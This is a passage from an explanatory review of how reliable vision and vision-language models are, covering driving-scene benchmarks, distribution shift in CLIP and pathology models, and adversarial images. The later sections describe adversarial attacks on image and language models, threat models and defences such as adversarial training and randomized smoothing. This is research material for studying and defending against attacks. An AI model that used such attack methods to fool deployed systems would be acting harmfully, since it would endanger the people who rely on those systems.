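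This also explains why the two teams' results differ. Every prompt in Wang and colleagues' main test states the question in words, so the demonstrations only need to direct the model to the picture. In Shabtay and colleagues' harder setting, the model has to infer the question from the pictures. Large models are good at following written cues, but the Clock scores suggest that scale has helped much less with inferring the question from pictures.

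### Yes-or-no questions about road scenes

Road scenes are so regular that a model can get many answers right from expectation alone. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested this with 15 kinds of image damage and with no image at all. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving models in this test depended considerably on language priors when the image was poor. The models still gave plausible answers when they had no image.

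Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, built a more detailed test from 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" They tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, without demonstrations. They derived the correct answers by applying fixed rules to existing labels for weather, time of day, traffic lights and objects. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the rules can't capture everything a driver would consider, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

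The best three models scored between 75.8% and 78.3% on questions about bad weather, and the best score on questions about junctions was 80.2%. The published figures imply that a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 54% on both sets of questions, which makes these results less impressive.

The overall score also hides opposite biases. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the weather questions. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right and only 43.8% of the "yes" questions. Many of the questions ask whether a hazard is present or an action is necessary, so a bias towards "no" means missed hazards. Moondream, the smallest model, was biased towards "yes" and scored 34.0% on hazard questions at junctions, well below chance.

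Another set of questions covers where cars and pedestrians are, what they will do next, and what the driver should do. The best model scored 78.8%, and four others scored between 69% and 73%. About three-quarters of the correct answers appear to be "no", judging from the published accuracies, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten five of the six models.

### Blank images, altered weather and negation

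The most direct test of whether a model uses the image is to remove it. When Gangisetty and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank one, models often still recommended a driving action with confidence instead of flagging the lack of information. The researchers describe strong performance without images but don't give those scores alongside the main results, so we can't work out how many of the 78.3 points the picture contributed.

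The researchers also used software to add fog, rain or snow to 24 clear daytime scenes, keeping the rest of each scene the same. The models changed their answers for 13.4% to 39.3% of the pairs, averaging 29.2%. The researchers interpret this as too little sensitivity to the scene. That may be right, but their measure counts changed answers, not correct ones. Fog should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether there is a traffic light, so the ideal score is below 100% but unknown. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, yet it was about 10 points less accurate on the weather questions than the best three models.

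A model that has worked out from the image that the driver should stop should answer "yes" to "Should the driver stop?" and "no" to the negated question. On negated weather questions, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gets 50%, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning left 78.5% to 87.1% of the answers unchanged, so the models weren't simply sensitive to wording.

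An engineer could avoid the problem in a product by always asking the same question and never negating it. But the failure still affects what the ordinary scores mean. If a model gives the same answer to a question and its opposite, at least one of those answers was not based on a judgement about the scene, and the ordinary score still counts such an answer as correct when it happens to be right.

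### Glare, fog and misplaced confidence

A safety engineer can tolerate some wrong answers if the system signals low confidence, because a runtime monitor can then trigger a safe response. Mammen and colleagues, some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, tested whether five models with 4 to 10 billion parameters give this signal. Two of the models, including Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, are made for driving. The researchers added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens to images from four sets of driving questions.

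Damaging the images changed accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests by at most about two points. The models may be robust to the damage, or they may hardly use the images. Questions in NuScenes-QA-mini depend more on finding and counting particular objects, and glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on them from 42.1% to 29.5%.

To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers sorted the answers into groups $b$ of similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

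$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in group $b$. A weather forecaster whose "70%" days turn out rainy 70% of the time would have an error of zero. For Qwen3.5-9B the error was 49.5 points on clear images and 63.4 under glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% under glare, while its accuracy fell by nearly 13 points. A monitor that relied on this confidence would have received no warning.

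The researchers also tried a more elaborate uncertainty score that accounts for how much the relevant parts of the image contribute to the answer. They measured how often a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The score was less useful under glare, when it was most needed. The rate fell from 67.0% on clear images to 60.0% under glare for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 64.7% to 52.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

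Estimating distance was hardest. On one set of questions, which required answers within 25% of the true distance and 10 degrees of the true direction, the best model got 18.1% right on clear images. An emergency brake depends on such estimates, which is one reason SMIRK uses radar for distance and the camera only for recognising pedestrians.

### Attempts to improve reliability

Mammen and colleagues also tested Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's own attention to find and emphasise the relevant parts of an image, without further training. On clear images it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points on the driving theory questions and 8.0 points on NuScenes-QA-mini, and most of these gains remained when the images were damaged. But it lowered Alpamayo's accuracy on the distance questions by 4.1 points, and LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini by 4.0 points.

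Higher accuracy didn't always come with more reliable confidence. Alpamayo answered more theory questions correctly, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The method usually takes less than a second per image, but about three seconds in the worst case. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in one second.

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 robot perception contest with 143 registered teams. One of its five tracks, built on DriveBench, required models to answer driving questions when images were damaged or conditions had changed. Teams could adapt their models and prompts to the task. The winning team's final score was 61.0%, and the runner-up's was 58.6%. These scores combine several question types that are marked differently, so they aren't comparable with the yes-or-no results, but they are far from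 the near-perfect scores that large models reach on many text benchmarks.

### Road tests of small models

None of these road-scene tests covers a frontier model from 2026. The models tested by Gangisetty and colleagues have at most 8 billion parameters, and those tested by Mammen and colleagues have at most 10 billion. DriveBench and the RoboSense contest date from 2025, and the contest's results table doesn't list each entry's model size. These results therefore don't show whether larger models would use the image more reliably.

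Among the models Gangisetty and colleagues tested, the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better on weather questions than the three with 2 or 3 billion. Size may not be the reason, because the models also differed in their data and training methods. Nor does size explain the results on negation, where two models of similar size scored 73.4% and 44.2%.

In Wang and colleagues' results, demonstrations did little to counter expectation in the Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but did more in those with 32 and 235 billion. Tests of small models can therefore be misleading about larger ones, and the same could be true of road scenes. In a fair test, researchers would give large models real driving images, with and without demonstrations, and also publish the scores for blank images.

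Even a favourable result might not help a car. Mammen and colleagues limited their test to 10 billion parameters because larger models need more time and computation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the large, selective gains appeared at 32 billion parameters and above and required 16 example images in every prompt.

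## Accuracy when images differ from the training data

A model that does use the image can still make mistakes when images differ from its training data, for example because of snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar city. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's accuracy on images from the same source as its training data (ordinary accuracy) with its accuracy on images from a different source (shifted accuracy). Shifted accuracy is usually lower, but in many cases researchers can predict it closely from ordinary accuracy.

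### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data that differed from its training data against its accuracy on data that resembled it. For many kinds of difference, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and tested on pictures that other researchers later collected in the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For models trained on satellite photos from 2002 to 2013 and tested on photos from 2016 to 2018, it explained 98.4%.

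The line is straight only if the axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. One way to do this is to replace an accuracy $p$ with its logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted}) \approx w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(\text{ordinary}) + b$$

Suppose the slope $w$ is 1 and the intercept $b$ is −1. A model with 76% accuracy on ordinary images has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 1 gives 0.15, which corresponds to 53.8% accuracy on shifted images. Subtracting 1 from the logit divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so a model with 99% ordinary accuracy is predicted to reach 97.3% on shifted images. That is much more accurate than the first model, but its error rate is still 2.7 times as high on shifted images as on ordinary ones.

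Effective robustness is the part of a model's shifted accuracy that the line doesn't predict. If $\beta$ is the prediction, then

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

If the model with 76% ordinary accuracy scores 70% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is 70 − 53.8 = 16.2 points. A model with 86.4% ordinary accuracy would be expected to score 70%, so its effective robustness at that score would be zero.

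Miller and colleagues varied model size, length of training and the amount of training data from the same source. All three changes moved models along the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on images that differ from the training data. On these tests, scale therefore improved accuracy on such images only by improving ordinary accuracy.

The researchers prove that such a line appears in a simple artificial case. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and the shift changes the distance between the clouds, changes their width, and pushes them in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the push has little effect on accuracy. The other two changes affect every linear classifier by the same factor, and deviations from the line shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The proof does not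 apply if an opponent who knows the model chooses the direction of the push, or if the training data contained information about that direction, which could lift the model above the line.

The line does not always hold. When the researchers added a common type of random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation in the models' accuracy. The worst exception was on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A developer who chose among these models by ordinary accuracy could have picked one that was useless at the new hospital.

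### CLIP and natural shifts

CLIP, a model that encodes images and text, was the strongest early evidence that the GPT-3 approach could make vision more robust. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. To classify a picture, CLIP converts the picture and each category name into vectors, then the software chooses the category whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

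Such classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories with about 1.28 million training images. Radford and colleagues also used seven test sets with natural shifts, meaning new pictures from other sources, including sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and objects seen from odd angles. ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

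Most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled photos. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on renditions and 3.8 on objects in unusual positions. CLIP kept more of its effective robustness when it was adapted with fewer labelled examples. A carmaker would normally adapt a purchased model to photos from its own cameras and roads. The adapted model would probably score higher on the carmaker's own test images, but that gain might not extend to conditions missing from those images.

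### Variety of training images

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective.

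To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained some models on the captions and others on the category labels of the same photos. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of model were about equally accurate on images that differed from the training data, so captions alone added no effective robustness. On another set of 15 million photos, the researchers matched the accuracy of CLIP-style training without a language model by searching the captions for category names. Only changing the training images produced large gains in robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on millions of varied images without having them labelled.

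Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the cause of effective robustness because more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line relating accuracy on standard test images to accuracy on images that differ from the training data. But larger web collections also tend to be more varied, so scaling up the data often raises effective robustness.

The experiments support Fang and colleagues' conclusion well, but they don't show which property of the training images helps. A model might learn to recognise objects in general from the variety of images, or its training data might already include the supposedly unfamiliar kinds of picture.

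### A fairer baseline

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) object to how researchers had calculated CLIP's effective robustness. The usual method fits a line that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted test sets from its ImageNet accuracy, which is treated as ordinary accuracy for every model. But CLIP models didn't train on ImageNet, so it is already a shifted test set for them, and their accuracy on it tends to be low. The line then predicts too low an accuracy on the other test sets, and the models seem to exceed expectations.

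Which models look more robust can depend on the dataset used for the horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned photos. The CLIP models looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC photos.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary test sets at once, with accuracies $x$ and $y$:

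$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted}) \approx w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

On four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The new formula also fitted the data better. For renditions in the LAION comparison, it explained 98% of the variation, compared with 22% for ImageNet accuracy alone.

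This is a good argument against crediting CLIP's training method with special robustness. But the models are still just as accurate on sketches, and an engineer cares about how often a detector is right in snow, whether or not a regression could have predicted it. The analysis also requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, so outsiders can't apply it to a model whose data are private, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. A test set drawn from LAION presumably contains drawings as well as photos, so some of what the old calculation counted as robustness to drawings would now count as ordinary accuracy.

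### Sketches in the training data

Two studies checked how much CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that resemble the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Similarity affected accuracy on individual pictures. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained no close matches, and up to 69% when it contained duplicates.

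The team then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet, and retrained CLIP. Overall accuracy on the shifted tests fell only slightly, so CLIP's success doesn't depend mainly on near-copies of the test images.

But removing pictures that resemble particular test sketches leaves millions of other sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They used most of these images to train a classifier to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the set from which the 2023 study had removed images similar to the test images.

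When the researchers trained CLIP only on 57 million natural images, it did noticeably worse on renditions such as drawings. They conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation, because the model has already seen the kind of picture that the test treats as new. This is convincing for drawings, and it explains why removing near-copies had made so little difference. But broad training isn't necessarily as unhelpful for every other shift. A car's camera never produces pencil sketches, and a model trained on clear-weather photos might handle light snow better than cartoons.

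These results also make the disagreement with Fang and colleagues smaller than it looks. All of the studies trace CLIP's advantage to its training images. The later ones suggest that, at least for sketches and paintings, much of the benefit comes from having similar pictures in the training data.

### Blur, frost and darkness

Synthetic corruptions are changes software makes to existing pictures, such as blur, noise or artificial fog. The 75% figure for CLIP doesn't cover them, because OpenAI's comparison used only natural shifts. Earlier research found that several techniques that help with synthetic corruptions don't consistently help with natural shifts, so success on one is weak evidence about the other.

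In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures classified correctly, averaged over several strengths of each alteration.

| Alteration | CLIP, zero-shot | DINOv2, with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
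| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random noise | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

The worst alterations seem to affect CLIP about twice as much as the other model, but this is partly because CLIP made more errors to begin with. Frost, defocus and glass blur raised the number of errors by 22 to 33% in both models. The study included no conventional classifier trained only on ImageNet, so it can't show whether broad pretraining helps against these alterations.

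Liu and colleagues also measured how far an encoder's vector for a picture moves when software alters the picture. The vectors of larger CLIP models generally moved more than those of smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. The study compared only two pairs of CLIP models and one pair of DINOv2 models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does count against assuming that larger encoders are more stable. Fine-tuning CLIP on compressed versions of only 20,000 images made its vectors more stable with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

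Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, applied a similar test to road scenes. He used CLIP to compare each image with phrases that describe hazards, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", and with phrases that describe safe scenes, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \max_{h \in H} s(x, h) - \max_{n \in N} s(x, n)$$

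where $s$ measures how well the image $x$ matches a phrase, $H$ contains the hazard phrases and $N$ the safe ones. A positive score counts as a hazard. Richards altered 2,000 road images in seven ways, at five strengths each, and recorded how often the verdict changed.

| Alteration | Verdict changed | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Part of the image covered | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
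| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Average of all seven | 14.4% | 9.6% | 4.8% |

Whether the changes are missed hazards or false alarms matters as much as how many there are. Motion blur mostly caused missed hazards, which for SMIRK would mean missing a pedestrian, while covering part of the image mostly caused false alarms, the equivalent of ghost braking. A developer who looked only at the average would not know which kind of error to guard against.

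These figures measure consistency, because Richards compared each verdict with CLIP's verdict on the clean image and had no labels for the true hazards. They also weight mild damage the same as extreme damage, which went as far as covering 60% of the picture, so they don't estimate how often a verdict would change on a real drive. The method is simple, and a detector trained on road images might be much more consistent.

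The distance an image's vector moved did not reliably predict how much the hazard score changed. The correlation was 0.71 for image compression but only 0.27 for covered images. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly in line with this movement, but they averaged over many ImageNet pictures. A safety monitor has to judge individual frames, and its verdict on a frame can change even when the vector moves only slightly.

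### Tissue slides from other hospitals

Medicine offers a second test of whether large image models stay accurate in safety-critical use. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides, which many hospitals now digitise. Stains and scanners differ between hospitals in ways unrelated to the disease, and developers have trained large foundation models on digitised slides partly to handle this variation.

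In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared how well twelve of these foundation models and two conventional networks could tell cancerous tissue from other tissue in four sets of images. They left each foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. They used AUC, as in the experiments with artificial grammars, but here it compares the scores of cancerous and non-cancerous samples.

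To simulate a new hospital, the researchers sorted the images into groups of similar pictures and tested each classifier on a group left out of its training data. AUC was lower than with a random split, by 0.02 on the easiest dataset and 0.23 on the hardest. Part of the 0.23 drop occurred because the random split had put images from the same patient in both the training and test data, which inflated the original score. AUC fell by about 0.07 on average for the better foundation models, and by up to 0.36 for the conventional networks and some early foundation models.

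Broad pretraining on tissue images helped considerably, but adding parameters helped only up to a point. Across eleven kinds of alteration, including changes of stain, blur and compression, robustness improved modestly from small to mid-sized models and levelled off at 300 to 600 million parameters. Models with over a billion did no better. Yajnik and colleagues report a slight decline beyond 600 million on the test with dissimilar images, but the confidence interval for that slope reaches zero, so the decline may not be real. The models also came from different developers and differed in training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

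Other work in pathology suggests the same conclusion about size. The PathoROB benchmark checks whether a model places tissue images near others of the same biological type or near others from the same hospital. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). A model should need only the biology, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB revealed persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences across 20 foundation models.

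The latter paper also cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines. AUC stayed largely the same, but the relationship between the models' confidence and their accuracy changed. A hospital that checked only AUC on its new scanner would miss this change, and a doctor might act on the stated probability. Neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted which models would be robust.

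Developers can make progress when they aim for robustness directly. *HERO* (2026) presents a model trained on 500 million small images from about 575,000 slides, and its developers report that it was the most robust to differences in hospital, scanner and stain among the models they compared. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and the most robust model in it may still not be robust enough for diagnosis.

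### Rare conditions in broad training data

The case for large, varied training sets is partly simple arithmetic. If a condition appears in a fraction $f$ of images and a developer collects $N$ of them at random, the expected number of examples is

$$\text{expected examples} = N f$$

If a condition appears in one image in a million, a random set the size of ImageNet would contain about one example of it, and a random set the size of CLIP's training data would contain about 400. A larger training set therefore makes it less likely that a condition on the road will be entirely new to the model.

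The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows $f$ for most conditions, and $f$ on the web can be very different from $f$ on the road because people choose what to photograph and publish. Handwritten digits are common in daily life, but CLIP's training data contained almost no images like those in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the MNIST images correctly, less than a basic statistical method applied to the raw pixels. Its performance could also be close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car. CLIP was trained on so much data in the hope that all data would be familiar to it, which Radford and colleagues call "a naive assumption".

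Searching the training data for the condition wouldn't reliably show whether a model can handle it either. Even for distinctive images such as drawings, the best estimates of their share of LAION ranged from 7.9% to 13.9%, depending on how strict the classifier was. Accuracy also doesn't depend only on whether the data contains similar examples. CLIP misclassified about three in ten of the sketches that had duplicates in LAION, yet it got 35% of the most unfamiliar sketches right, far better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

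A model can have high average accuracy on shifted images and still fail in a rare condition. If one test image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at dusk and the model misses every one, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. To find the failure, the developer would have to think of that condition, collect images of it and test the model on them. SMIRK's developers could list what their own images left out, but a carmaker that buys a model trained on web pictures usually can't do the same for that model's training data.

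## Adversarial images and mathematical guarantees

An attacker who knows the model can search for the image change that does the most damage, and that change can be too small for a person to notice. Snow and new cameras also change images, but those changes aren't chosen to fool the model. Accuracy on ordinary or snowy images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

Researchers can test a model's resistance to adversarial images by attacking it and counting the errors, or they can try to prove that no change to an image up to a stated size alters the model's answer. Scale has improved the results of both methods, but they are still far below the accuracy on unaltered images.

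### Threat models and adversarial training

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker might want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. In a white-box test the attacker has the model's weights, and in a black-box test the attacker doesn't. Researchers usually limit the change $\delta$ to an image by one of two measures of size:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

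Here $i$ runs over all the colour values in the picture, three for each pixel. The first measure is the largest change to any value, and the second combines the changes to all of them. Each colour value usually has 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 on the largest change therefore lets every value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the software searches for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. With weights $\theta$, loss $L$ and limit $\varepsilon$, the aim is

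$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the developer. The model has to process each image several times during the search, so a training step in a typical version takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

To evaluate the trained model, researchers attack it again and count the answers that are still correct. This count can only overstate the model's robustness, because a better attack might find harmful changes that this one missed. Attackers have broken most of the defences that were supported only by such tests.

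### The predicted cost of robustness on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more scale would solve the problem on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in ten categories. The best models were close to 100% accurate on unaltered pictures but only about 71% accurate under attack with the 8/255 limit. The researchers trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula for the loss:

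$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $N$ and $D$ become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

Guided by this formula, the team trained a model that reached 74% accuracy under attack. Training used 300 million generated pictures and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 of the fastest processors then available roughly 3,000 years.

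The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. In a small experiment, the researchers found that people also label about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. In the other 10%, the attack has changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the threat model, which counts an answer as wrong even if most people would give it.

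The 3,000-year figure comes from extrapolating one training method across nine orders of magnitude, so it is a poor forecast of what researchers will eventually achieve. It is more useful as evidence that scaling up that method is hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues use it this way, and call for better algorithms and network designs.

### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, they attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters by adding text to their inputs, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters.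 On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

With adversarial training, however, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example took more to process. At every size the researchers studied, if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models, but only if the trend continues well beyond 14 billion parameters.

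### More data or more parameters

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared attack success rates for 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. Averaged over six types of alteration, the rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

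The models with more parameters also tended to have more training data, so each of these figures includes some of the other factor's effect. When the researchers fitted both together, they obtained

$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The effect of data almost disappears, but the formula can't separate the number of images from their quality, and quality seems to matter a lot. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images. Two SigLIP models did nearly as well, but with about 155 times as many images. The models also differed in design and training method, so the formula describes this collection of models and doesn't isolate the effect of enlarging any one of them.

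These results cover a much milder threat than the CIFAR-10 attacks. All the changes were black-box, and none targeted the weak points of a particular network. The changes, many of them easy to see, included colour shifts, semi-transparent overlaid patterns, artistic renditions, and the blur and frost that other researchers treat as ordinary corruption. The gain from more parameters is evidence about robustness to such changes, but Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether it extends to attacks that use a model's weights.

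The researchers also fine-tuned a standard network on pictures with the overlaid patterns. It learned to cope with patterns of new shapes but not with new colours. In a test, six people correctly identified more than 93% of the pictures even under the strongest pattern, while the best models correctly identified about 87%.

### Adversarial pretraining on captioned images

A white-box attack can leave a standard vision-language model with almost no correct answers. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA, an open model with a 7-billion-parameter language component, and replaced its image encoder with several alternatives. The table shows average accuracy on image questions across four datasets, and a score for how closely the model's captions match human-written ones. The attack could change each colour value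 by up to 8/255.

| Image encoder | Adversarial training | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.6 | 0 | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | Fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet | 48.5 | 14.2 | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 36.6 | 10.1 | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-H | Web images with captions, then ImageNet | 44.6 | 21.3 | 82.9 | 32.9 |
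| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with captions | 51.9 | 25.9 | 96.1 | 41.6 |

In the black-box tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, CLIP and similar models lost about 28% of their correct answers on average. Here, LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder lost all of its correct answers on the question datasets.

AdvXLCLIP-L has the same design and size as the standard CLIP encoder, so its advantage must come from training. Its developers pretrained it like CLIP, but with adversarial changes to the pictures, and it lost very little accuracy on unaltered ones. Further adversarial training on ImageNet seems to do harm. A larger version of the encoder without that step scored about 44 on captioning under attack, compared with 32.9 for AdvXL-H, which is the same size but had the extra training. Radford and colleagues saw a similar effect when adapting CLIP to ImageNet cost it some accuracy on other kinds of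 picture.

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images with text is the critical factor, more than scale with images alone. The table supports the importance of this pretraining better than it supports the comparison with images alone. The image-only encoder, ViT-B/16, was also smaller and trained on less data (only ImageNet), so the effect of captions can't be separated from the effects of size and data. Isolating the role of text would require adversarially pretraining an encoder on a web-scale set of images without captions.

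The researchers also applied adversarial training to the rest of LLaVA. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, question-answering accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. With the standard CLIP encoder, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. If a purchased model has a fragile image encoder, a carmaker therefore probably can't make the model robust by adding adversarial training at the end.

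Even the best combination gets seven out of ten questions wrong under attack. The score also depends on the attack: FARE averaged 25.9% on questions under a simpler attack and 14.2% under the stronger one in the table, both with the same 8/255 limit. Nobody knows how far it would fall under an attack not yet invented.

Adding random noise to each image before the model processed it took much less computation and, surprisingly, raised the standard CLIP version's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders. The gain persisted when the attacker prepared for noise, but Malik and colleagues say it does not extend to attackers who can fully adapt to the defence.

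### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing also relies on noise, but comes with a proof. Take any classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Add independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, run $f$, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives the answer that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

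A small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ can flip the answer of $f$, but it can't affect $g$ much. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around it, and $\delta$ moves the whole cloud slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the shares of the different answers can't change much.

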